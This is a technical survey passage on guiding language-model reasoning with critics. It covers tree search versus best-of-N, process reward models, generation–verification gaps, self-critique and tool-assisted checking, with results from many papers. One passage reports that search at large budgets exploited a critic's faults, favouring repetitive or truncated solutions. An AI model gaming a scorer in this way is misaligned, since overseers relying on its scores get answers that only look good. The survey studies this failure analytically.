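Value is the more useful measure for deciding which branch to extend. Validity matters when someone will rely on the reasoning itself, since a high value only predicts that the final answer will be right. Liu and colleagues describe two models, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that predict validity and value separately. Other methods score a step by its progress, the change in value it causes. A step that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 25% gets −0.25, although the branch might still succeed.

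### Cheaper scores and rare solutions

Several recent designs try to avoid the cost of ratings and rollouts. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use a best-first method called Levin tree search, which makes no calls to a critic. The program always extends the state with the lowest

cost = depth / probability of the path

where the probability comes from the generator. In a simplified version of their example, the first step can go left, with a probability of 0.51, or right, with 0.49. The costs are 1.96 and 2.04, so the program goes left first. If the left state then splits into two equally likely steps, each costs 2 / 0.255, or 7.8. The program therefore switches to the right, where a single certain step reaches the solution at a cost of 4.1. A depth-first search would have explored everything on the left first.

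The method also guarantees that if the sampled tree contains a finished answer at depth d with probability p, the program extends at most d/p states before it finds a finished answer. The program returns the first one it reaches, which may be wrong. With the number of model calls fixed, the method was at least as accurate as depth-first and beam search on block stacking, logic and sorting tasks with four models. But it handles unusual solutions badly, since under this bound a three-step answer with a probability of 1% could take up to 300 extensions.

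A step can also be probable because it is generic. "Let us consider the problem carefully" fits almost any question. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, correct for this by comparing the probability of a partial solution S with and without the question q:

score = log [p(S | q) / p(S)]

A step adds 2.3 to the score if the question raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.20, while a generic step whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.2. The program sums these contributions as the solution grows and uses the total in a beam search without rollouts.

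On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 75.8% correctly with MITS, compared with 68.1% for RAP and 66.5% for Tree of Thoughts. MITS also beat both on CommonsenseQA, with 84.8%, but rStar, another tree search, reached 85.7%. All the models tested were small. MITS scores a solution by how closely it is tied to the question, so a wrong calculation that uses the question's numbers can score as high as a correct one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the highest score can be misleading, so they choose the final answer by multiplying each solution's score by the share of top solutions that agree with it.

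In *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, Hong, Yu and Pan (2026) try to find correct solutions that the generator rarely writes. They argue that reinforcement learning makes such solutions even rarer. Over 300 training steps, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to uncommon correct solutions fell to about a third of its original level, while the probability of the most common ones rose by a factor of 1.6. Their method, ARTS, trains the critic but not the generator.

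The critic learns to estimate flow. A correct final answer has a flow of 10 and a wrong one 0.1, and an unfinished solution's flow is ideally the sum of its continuations' flows. An unfinished solution with one correct and one wrong continuation has a flow of 10.1, and one with one correct and 19 wrong continuations has a flow of 11.9. An ordinary critic, which scores by average success, would give them 50% and 5%, so the search would probably drop the second.

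On problems that the generator never solved in 16 attempts after reinforcement learning, ARTS solved 6.9%, compared with 2.7% for picking a solution at random and 1.7% for standard trained critics. On all of MATH-500, it solved 74.6%, almost the same as the generator trained by reinforcement learning (74.7%). ARTS reached 74.6% by choosing among 16 finished solutions, so the result is evidence that the critic can recognise good answers, but it doesn't test how well the critic would guide a search step by step.

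## How accurate a critic must be for tree search to pay

A critic that is accurate enough for best-of-N, where it chooses once among finished answers, may still be too inaccurate for tree search, where it must choose well at every level.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a search keeps one branch at each level, and the right branch survives each level with probability s, independently of the other levels. It then survives d levels with probability

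survival = sᵈ

If a critic keeps the right branch with probability s = 0.95 at each level, the branch survives ten levels about 60% of the time and twenty levels about 36% of the time. At s = 0.99, the figures are 90% and 82%.

A search can still be worth this risk, because it can find answers that best-of-N would almost never generate. Suppose the generator gets each of ten steps right half the time. One draft in 1,024 is then correct on average, so eight drafts include a correct one less than 1% of the time. A search that proposes eight candidates for each step generates about the same amount of text and has a correct candidate at every step 96% of the time. Even if the critic picks a correct candidate only 95% of the time at each step, the search succeeds in about 58% of cases. But if the generator gets each step right 95% of the time, eight drafts almost always include a correct one,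 and the critic only has to recognise it once. How accurate the critic must be therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the generator.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this advantage. As answers get longer, the number of drafts that best-of-N needs can grow exponentially, while the main term in the paper's guarantee for beam search grows only polynomially. The search prunes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a separate reward model only on finished answers. The proof assumes that, at every length, the beginning of the right answer is more probable than any other beginning by a clear margin. The paper also constructs a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one branch loses the right answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. Because the assumption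 makes the right answer the generator's most probable one, the guarantee doesn't cover problems where the generator favours a mistake.

### What wider beams change

Keeping two branches instead of one helps a great deal if the critic's errors are independent. Suppose each level has eight candidates, only one of them right, and each wrong candidate has a 0.73% chance of outscoring the right one. Keeping only the top-scoring branch then retains the right one 95% of the time at each level. Keeping the top two loses it only when at least two wrong candidates outscore it, about once in 900 levels. The chance of retaining the right branch through ten levels rises from 60% to 99%.

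Keeping a second branch loses most of its benefit when the critic scores the correct step too low, because every wrong candidate then outscores it. If such errors cause four of the five percentage points lost at each level, keeping two branches raises the chance that the correct path survives ten levels to only about 66%.

The survival formula is also too pessimistic when the critic's errors are correlated from one level to the next. Suppose the critic never drops the right branch on 90% of problems, but drops it half the time at each level on the other 10%. Average survival at the first level is still 95%, but the right branch reaches the tenth level on about 90% of problems instead of the 60% the formula predicts, because the errors fall on the same few problems.

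A larger pool of candidates also gives wrong ones more chances to get a high score by luck. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model this with one right candidate among n. The right candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the critic's scores have random noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong score then exceeds the average wrong score by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), which cancels out the quality gap when

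n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This happens at two or three candidates if the gap is as large as the noise, at eight if it is twice as large, and at 91 if it is three times as large. Small improvements in the critic therefore allow a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't imply their conclusion that search does harm beyond this limit. If right steps score higher on average and the noise is the same for all candidates, the top-scoring candidate is at least as likely to be right as one picked at random. Search does worse than no search only if the critic systematically scores wrong steps above right ones.

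Widening a search sometimes seems to lower accuracy when branches are ranked by the generator's own probabilities. Dalal and colleagues ranked branches by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Keeping four branches instead of one lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 5.4 points and Mistral 7B's by 3.9, and left Qwen2.5 7B's unchanged. These losses are small enough to be noise, but a larger study had similar results. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran beam search by probability with eight open models on AIME and GPQA, and found that wider beams either made no difference or lowered accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the search kept more than two branches. Both studies used probability as the score, so they are only weak evidence about trained critics.

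### A controlled test on SQL and arithmetic

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) set the critic's accuracy directly. CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL queries for questions from the Spider and Bird benchmarks, and Python programs for GSM8K problems. An oracle scored each program by comparing its result with the correct one. The system used the true score with a chosen probability and otherwise inverted it, so a perfect program could get 0 and a useless one 1.

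The study compared best-of-5 (called re-ranking in the paper) with repeated revision and Monte Carlo tree search. The tree search added one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. The generator completed each candidate, and the new step received the highest score among its completions.

Best-of-5's accuracy rose steadily as the scores became more reliable. Tree search did worse than the other two methods when the scores were right 80% of the time or less, but it improved sharply at 90% and overtook them. It took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because of the completions. Using the highest score probably made tree search more sensitive to the critic's errors. If a branch has five worthless completions, the chance that at least one gets an inverted score is 67% when the critic is 80% accurate and 41% when it is 90% accurate.

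Chen and colleagues then measured real critics on pairs of one right and one wrong program, counting how often the right one got the higher score. They also gave the critics execution feedback. A program that failed to run got a score of zero, and otherwise the critic saw its output. The table shows accuracy before and after adding this feedback.

| Critic | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
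| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% → 83.6% | 49.4% → 79.6% | 62.2% → 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% → 88.5% | 62.1% → 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 89.2% | 72.1% → 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no feedback | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Feedback raised accuracy by up to 30.2 points on SQL but by no more than 8.4 on arithmetic. In 25 of 50 sampled pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, the program it preferred couldn't run. Python programs for school arithmetic problems usually run even when their reasoning is wrong, so a critic has less to gain from feedback on them.

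With feedback, GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 90% accurate on both SQL benchmarks, the level at which tree search began to win in the simulation. The next table shows how many questions each method then answered correctly.

| Critic with feedback | Spider, best-of-5 | Spider, tree search | Bird, best-of-5 | Bird, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 65.5% | 62.5% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
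| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Oracle | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Tree search had no clear advantage with any real critic, even at 90% accuracy. The only statistically significant gain came with the oracle on Spider. On GSM8K, tree search with GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 51.0% of problems, compared with 47.6% for best-of-5. The difference was not significant, and tree search ran on only 100 of the 500 problems.

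90% is not a general threshold, because the simulated errors were random, while a real critic may make the same mistake about many similar programs. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to how well the critic will judge the programs a search finds, because the search keeps generating new ones and selects those that score highest, including any that the critic overrates.

Using the strongest critic they tested in full on each task, Chen and colleagues found 61 questions across the three benchmarks that best-of-5 answered correctly and tree search did not. In 35 of these, the critic scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 26, the search stopped before finding a right program, which a better critic alone might not have fixed. GPT-4 Turbo, the only critic clearly above 90% on any task, was too expensive to include in the full comparison.

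The search's running time matters as much as the critic's accuracy. On Bird, tree search with GPT-3.5 Turbo and feedback took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 seconds for best-of-5. In that time, a system could write and score roughly 70 drafts instead of five, but the experiment didn't test whether 70 drafts would have done better than either method.

### Trained critics on mathematics

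Process reward models are trained to judge single steps, so they should be the critics best suited to tree search. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested one on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the critic was the process reward model from the same family.

| Method | Average accuracy |
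|---|---|
| Oracle choosing among 8 drafts | 79.8% |
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four branches | 71.9% |
| Majority vote over 8 drafts | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search, two versions | 46.0% and 48.1% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens. Greedy search also did no better with 20 candidates per step (71.2%) than with six (71.6%). The oracle's result shows that the generator often wrote correct answers that the critic failed to choose.

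Differences in how much each search relied on scores for unfinished solutions probably explain much of the pattern. This version of Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions. Best-first search, which compares unfinished solutions of different lengths, was by far the least accurate. Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the critic's score at each step and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on most problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which the critic's training had covered.

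Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect critic. Early in a solution, the generator may still succeed or fail from the same position, so no score could predict the outcome exactly. But a search still has to prune at these early steps, using whatever information the scores contain. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one critic, each with 7 billion parameters, which isn't enough to show that all process reward models have this weakness. They expect the result to hold for others with the same faults.

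Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined the candidate solutions that a critic discards. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and trained two kinds of critic, one to predict whether each step was correct and the other to predict whether the solution would end in a right answer. They compared beam search with independent sampling by coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer.

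With a single solution, search guided by the step critic was more than 20 points ahead of sampling on GSM8K. At 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH, search with the outcome critic lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, and so wrote roughly eight times as much text as sampling. This extra computing partly explains its early lead.

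The comparison shows that the searches were losing right answers that the generator could produce, but it doesn't prove that search would give worse final answers. Coverage favours independent drafts because they tend to be more varied, and a system that must return one answer still has to pick the right one. To find where the searches lost right answers, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome critic, the critic's ranking eliminated every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. On MATH, one success in 16 completions was enough for a candidate to count as valid, so some of the eliminated candidates had only a slim chance of leading to the right answer.

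Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates out of 64, Yu and colleagues relied less on the ranking and drew eight at random, with somewhat better odds for high scores. At least one valid candidate then survived selection more often. The gain on MATH was largest, at 6.1 points, when the draw was closest to uniform. On problems from a difficulty level that the critic hadn't seen in training, the gain reached 11.8 points. The top eight candidates may resemble one another, so that one misjudgement affects them all, while a random draw preserves more variety. If so, the cause is the same correlation between errors that limits wider beams.

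Scoring finished text was also more reliable in this study. When the generator completed each candidate once and the same critic scored the complete solution, valid candidates survived more often in all four settings, by 1.7 to 6.0 points, but the extra completions required more computation.

### When search did better

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for search with an imperfect critic. It compares beam search with best-of-N on MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model as the generator and allowing each method the same number of generated solutions, up to 256. Both methods added up the critic's scores for all solutions that reached the same final answer, then chose the answer with the highest total. Neither method used an exact checker.

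Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but often fell below it as the budget grew. The results also varied widely with the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest, neither method made much progress.

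This fits the earlier calculation. When the generator usually succeeds, best-of-N already has many right drafts to choose from, and a search only adds chances to discard them. When the generator rarely succeeds, a search can find right answers that would otherwise be missing. If it can't produce the necessary steps, no critic can select them. Cinquin and colleagues' generator produced a right answer within eight drafts for almost 80% of problems, so search may have had little to add on much of their test.

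At large budgets, search also exploited faults in the critic. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others consisted of only one or two steps. Snell and colleagues also tried looking up to three steps ahead before scoring each candidate, which should give a more accurate score, but with the same compute this generally did worse than the other methods. They attribute this to the compute used by the extra steps as well as to the critic's faults.

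The critic's training data may have contributed to their positive result. They first trained a critic on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. So they trained another on completions by their own PaLM 2 generator, which made its scores estimates of that generator's chance of success.

Choosing the better method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computing, for example 16 generated solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computing to keep the saving.

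### Critic, computing or checker

Several newer results also favour search, but many of them use a weaker comparison. When Dalal and colleagues replaced perplexity with a process reward model, keeping four branches raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. They tested 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including medicine and logic. The generators and search procedure stayed the same, and only the search with the better critic improved, so extra computing alone can't explain the gain.

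However, the experiment compared the search with a single sample. With four branches, the search generated 16 candidates at every step, and using the same reward model to choose among 16 complete drafts might have worked as well. The experiment shows that search needs a good critic, but not that search works better than using that critic to choose among complete drafts.

The same problem affects many of the larger gains in the literature. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves results by 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where unit tests or numeric checkers can verify the final answer. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so a fairer test would compare tree search with best-of-N, using the same checker and the same amount of computing.

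An exact checker also removes the main danger of a large search, which is accepting a wrong answer. A longer search can then only find more right answers, and the critic's scores affect how soon it finds them. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, tree search with an oracle scored 5.2 points higher than best-of-5 on Spider but took at least ten times as long. Results like this support using search for tasks with reliable tests, but they don't show whether an ordinary critic is accurate enough.

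Snell and colleagues avoided both problems on the middle levels of difficulty, since they gave both methods the same generation budget and used no checker. A paper by He and colleagues also reports that their filtered beam search did better than best-of-N and voting on hard instances, and that longer reasoning affected it less. Their search used the generator's probabilities to prune paths, but the same kind of score didn't help in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on AIME and GPQA. The difference may arise because the theory requires the right path to be the most probable one, and on those benchmarks it often isn't.

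A developer can look for signs of an unreliable critic before running a full search. Dalal and colleagues recorded 2,770 selections by perplexity in high-school biology, and in 44% of them the two highest scores differed by less than 0.1. In one of these selections, the search dropped a path to the right answer because its score was 0.009 lower. Small differences suggest that the critic can't separate the candidates, though they can also mean that the candidates are equally good. A small trial on problems with known answers is more informative. Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing a search that keeps two branches with a single sample, but best-of-N with the same critic and the same number of tokens would be a better baseline than a single sample.

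## Tasks and tools that make checking easier than solving

How often a critic is wrong depends heavily on what it has to check. In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain each of the numbers 1 to 4 once. Checking a filled grid requires only going through these twelve short lists and comparing the grid with the printed clues, while solving the puzzle may require trying several numbers and undoing them. By contrast, a model without a source to consult needs the same knowledge to check that Paris is the capital of France as it would to name the capital.

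### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a quantity they could measure. Write f(y | x) for the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x, and J(f) for the generator's average score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J(f) is its accuracy. The critic g gives every answer a weight w(x, y), which changes the probabilities to

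f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(x, y)

The generation–verification gap is the improvement that results:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

If the critic only accepts or rejects, the weights are 1 and 0, and the gap on a single question is the verifier gain, which is precision minus accuracy. Over many questions, the definition averages the gaps on individual questions, so it matches the accuracy of resampling rather than the pooled precision. The gap on a question is zero if the generator always or never answers it correctly, because then no weighting can change the share of right answers.

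A generator that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. Raising accuracy on a question from 60% to 82% gains 22 of a possible 40 points, a relative gap of 55%.

They sampled 128 answers per question and had the same model judge each answer once. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy and gap for three sizes of Qwen2 on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 288 Sudoku puzzles with 4×4 grids. For the factual questions, it gives the better result from two acceptance thresholds.

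| Parameters | Facts, accuracy | Facts, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 16.99 points |

On factual tasks, self-checking added less than a point at any model size. On Sudoku, it helped only models of about 70 billion parameters, almost tripling the largest model's accuracy to about 26%, although most medium-sized models could improve their answers to school mathematics problems. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids. The factual and Sudoku results aren't fully comparable, because the Sudoku critic reasoned in writing, while the factual critic only gave a probability for the word "Correct".

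In school mathematics, the relative gap grew steadily with the compute used to train the model, at least when the critic reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10. When the two models were varied separately, a larger critic increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it.

A year earlier, Luo and colleagues had found the same split between reasoning and facts. Larger PaLM 2 models were better at judging their own mathematics, but models of every size stayed near chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also accept it when checking. The test was deliberately hard because it used the most common wrong answer to each question.

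### Facts a model recognises but cannot recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that checking a fact can be easier than recalling it, but only for facts that a model has seen a moderate amount in training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they repeatedly asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a given cure was right. The models could do neither at first, then learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it, and most could do both after enough training.

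Davidson and colleagues found the same three stages in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The web covers share prices most and lottery numbers least. Better-covered and more recent facts tended to be in the last stage, where the models could recall facts as well as they could check them. An average over a whole benchmark mixes facts from all three stages, which may be one reason the earlier gap on Natural Questions was so small.

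However, the two studies measure different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the answers to be judged, while Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers. If a model can identify the right cure but never generates it, its critic has no right answer to keep, so the gap is zero by the 2024 definition.

For example, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of basketball scores from 2013, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it had an even chance of recalling each score on every attempt, and rejected its own mistakes as often as the altered scores, resampling would raise its accuracy to 87% by the earlier formula. If it only ever recalled the same half of the scores, resampling would leave it at 50%. The study didn't test resampling or best-of-N, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Its results are still a reason to use a model as a critic of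 answers from elsewhere, even on facts that the model can't reliably recall.

Models have particular trouble checking facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained models on it, the models gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the American singles chart, where they were more likely to accept a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than a random song from the top ten. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve recall or checking, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

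### Self-critique against an exact checker

Logic puzzles and planning should suit a critic better than facts do, because everything needed to check an answer is in the question. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on four such tasks. It had to solve the Game of 24, colour the points of a small network so that no two connected points shared a colour, and plan how to restack blocks in Blocksworld. The fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, is the same planning problem with the words disguised, so a plan might include "succumb object a", an action that requires "pain" to be true.

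GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in response to a second prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with every earlier attempt and critique in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the critic with an ordinary program that made no mistakes. In one version, the program reported only that the answer was wrong. In another, it reported the first error, such as two connected points with the same colour. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback or history and answered the original question again, up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer. The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved.

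| Task | One draft | Self-critique | Checker says "wrong" | Checker names first error | Checker with fresh drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Telling the model only whether its answer was correct achieved 31 of the 33 points gained by naming the first error on the Game of 24, and all of the gain on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from having enough guesses and a checker that is never wrong. Fresh drafts also need less computation because the prompt doesn't grow. With 25 of them, GPT-4 solved 42 Game of 24 problems and 44 colouring problems.

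Blocksworld doesn't fit that conclusion, because the bare verdict kept only 20 of the 47 points there, and naming the first error solved 19 more problems than fresh drafts did. Blocksworld was also the only task on which self-critique helped. A likely reason is that the first impossible action shows which part of a plan to change, whereas knowing that an expression equals 12 gives little indication of how to reach 24.

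GPT-4's error rates as a critic explain much of the damage on the other tasks.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 30 of 500 proposed solutions. Only five of those 30 (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of all 500, so a user would have done better to ignore its verdicts, even though 72% of them were right. Its critiques often described connections that didn't exist. One imagined clash is enough to reject a correct colouring, so a critic that misreads one connection in 20 as a clash would reject a correct colouring with 20 connections about 64% of the time.

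Disguising the words in Blocksworld raised the false rejection rate from 15.5% to 97.1%, even though both versions need the same steps to check. So a check that is simple for a program may be hard for a model that hasn't seen the problem in that form, as with Sudoku and the smaller Qwen models. Stechly and colleagues argue that computer science results about which problems are easier to check than to solve may not apply to language models at all, if they work mainly by a kind of approximate retrieval.

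In the Game of 24, the generator was right so rarely that most of the drafts the critic accepted would be wrong, even though the critic's error rates look low enough to be useful. If five of 100 drafts were correct, a critic with these rates would accept about four of them and about ten of the 95 wrong ones. A revision loop also passes the critic's explanations to the generator, and these were often mistaken.

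### Whether newer models change the result

These figures come from GPT-4, which doesn't write a long chain of reasoning unless prompted to. A reasoning model can check the connections in a network one by one, so the 96% false rejection rate would probably change the most. Testing this would require measuring a reasoning model's error rates on the same tasks, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 below is less direct.

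*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on graph colouring and attributes their errors to features of the problem that the models made up. These resemble the imaginary connections in GPT-4's critiques, but the models were solving problems, not checking solutions. *CORE* (2026) reports that Self-Refine solved 75.0% of 200 Game of 24 problems and voting solved 78.0%, while on a blocks task Self-Refine led by 55.0% to 48.0%. A second set of results in the paper shows the same pattern. This agrees with the earlier finding that self-critique suits block stacking better than arithmetic puzzles, though comparing whole methods can't separate the critic's contribution from the generator's.

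Better generators may also need less checking. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) claims that an improved way of prompting models to plan can outperform earlier systems that relied on outside checkers. Even so, a short program can check a colouring or a plan with less computation than any model, so there is little reason to use a model as the checker where such a program exists.

### Searching, calculating and running code

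Most questions have no exact checker, but a critic can still gather evidence. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let a model use tools to judge its own draft. For a factual question, the model wrote a search query, read up to 400 characters from the top result, and could search again before writing its critique and a corrected answer. For mathematics, it wrote a Python program, ran it, and received the error message or the result. They repeated the experiments without the tools, so the model had to supply the evidence itself.

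The table shows ChatGPT's results. The first three rows give F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and the last two give the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | First draft | Revised without tools | Revised with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
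| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

On factual questions, revision gained an average of 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. Search lets the critic compare the draft with a passage instead of having to remember the answer. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points when it could run its programs and 4.5 when it could not. A program that multiplies the wrong two numbers still runs and prints a plausible result, so running it reveals little about a mistake in the reasoning. An older model, text-davinci-003, did need to run its programs on GSM8K, where revision raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 72.2% with the tool but lowered it to 68.3% without it.

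A fair test also has to let the generator search. Gou and colleagues included ReAct, in which ChatGPT searched while drafting. It scored 64.8 on AmbigNQ, 69.8 on TriviaQA and 50.2 on HotpotQA. Searching after the draft did better on all three, but by less than three points on HotpotQA. ReAct also may not have been a strong baseline, since it did worse on TriviaQA than answering without search.

Their most dramatic result needs more caution because Perspective, an online service that rates toxicity, both guided the revisions and graded the final text. The critic in effect had access to the oracle. When the model revised text using Perspective's scores, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When it revised without the scores, that chance rose to 22.3%.

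### Repairing programs that fail a test

Running tests can determine whether to reject a program, but not whether to repair it or write a new one. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared these options in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* The model wrote some programs and ran them on the tests. For each failure, it received an error message or an input that had produced the wrong output, then wrote an explanation and a repaired program. The baseline without repair was allowed the same total number of programs.

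On APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs. Ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger first batch is more likely to include a program that is nearly right. They also found that models tend to repair programs well on the same tasks where a fresh attempt often succeeds, which makes it hard to predict whether repairs or fresh attempts will work better.

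A correct verdict from the tests doesn't enable a model to find the bug, so the explanations limited the results. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the failures, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Weaker models also repaired more programs when a stronger model wrote the explanation. The tests were the same in each case, so the content of the critique mattered a great deal here, unlike in three of the four puzzle tasks.

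### What tests miss

The repair experiments used the complete set of tests both to stop the loop and to grade the result, which rules out false acceptances by definition. In ordinary use, tests cover only some of the possible inputs. If a bug affects a share q of inputs and a test suite has k inputs chosen at random, the program passes with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ

A bug that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 82% of the time with 20 randomly chosen test inputs, and 5% of the time with 300. Good testers catch more bugs by deliberately choosing unusual inputs, but they have to think of those inputs first.

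A program can also pass every test and still be insecure or slow on large inputs if nobody wrote tests for those requirements. If the generator writes its own tests, it can make the same mistake in the program and in the tests. This is one explanation for the wrong MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests in Reflexion. A test can be too strict, like the checker for the banking task that rejected every valid solution. Formal proof checkers leave no cases untested because they check every step of a proof, but someone still has to state the right theorem.

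### Harder problems and stronger generators

When no tool can determine whether an answer is correct, the critic's errors depend on both the problem and the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

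Critics rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that critics tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a critic whose own solution is wrong will reject a correct answer that disagrees with it. This happened in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

Whether a critic caught a wrong answer depended mainly on which model had written it. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while strong ones were more likely to make an early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Iyengar found a similar pattern in programs that pass unit tests.

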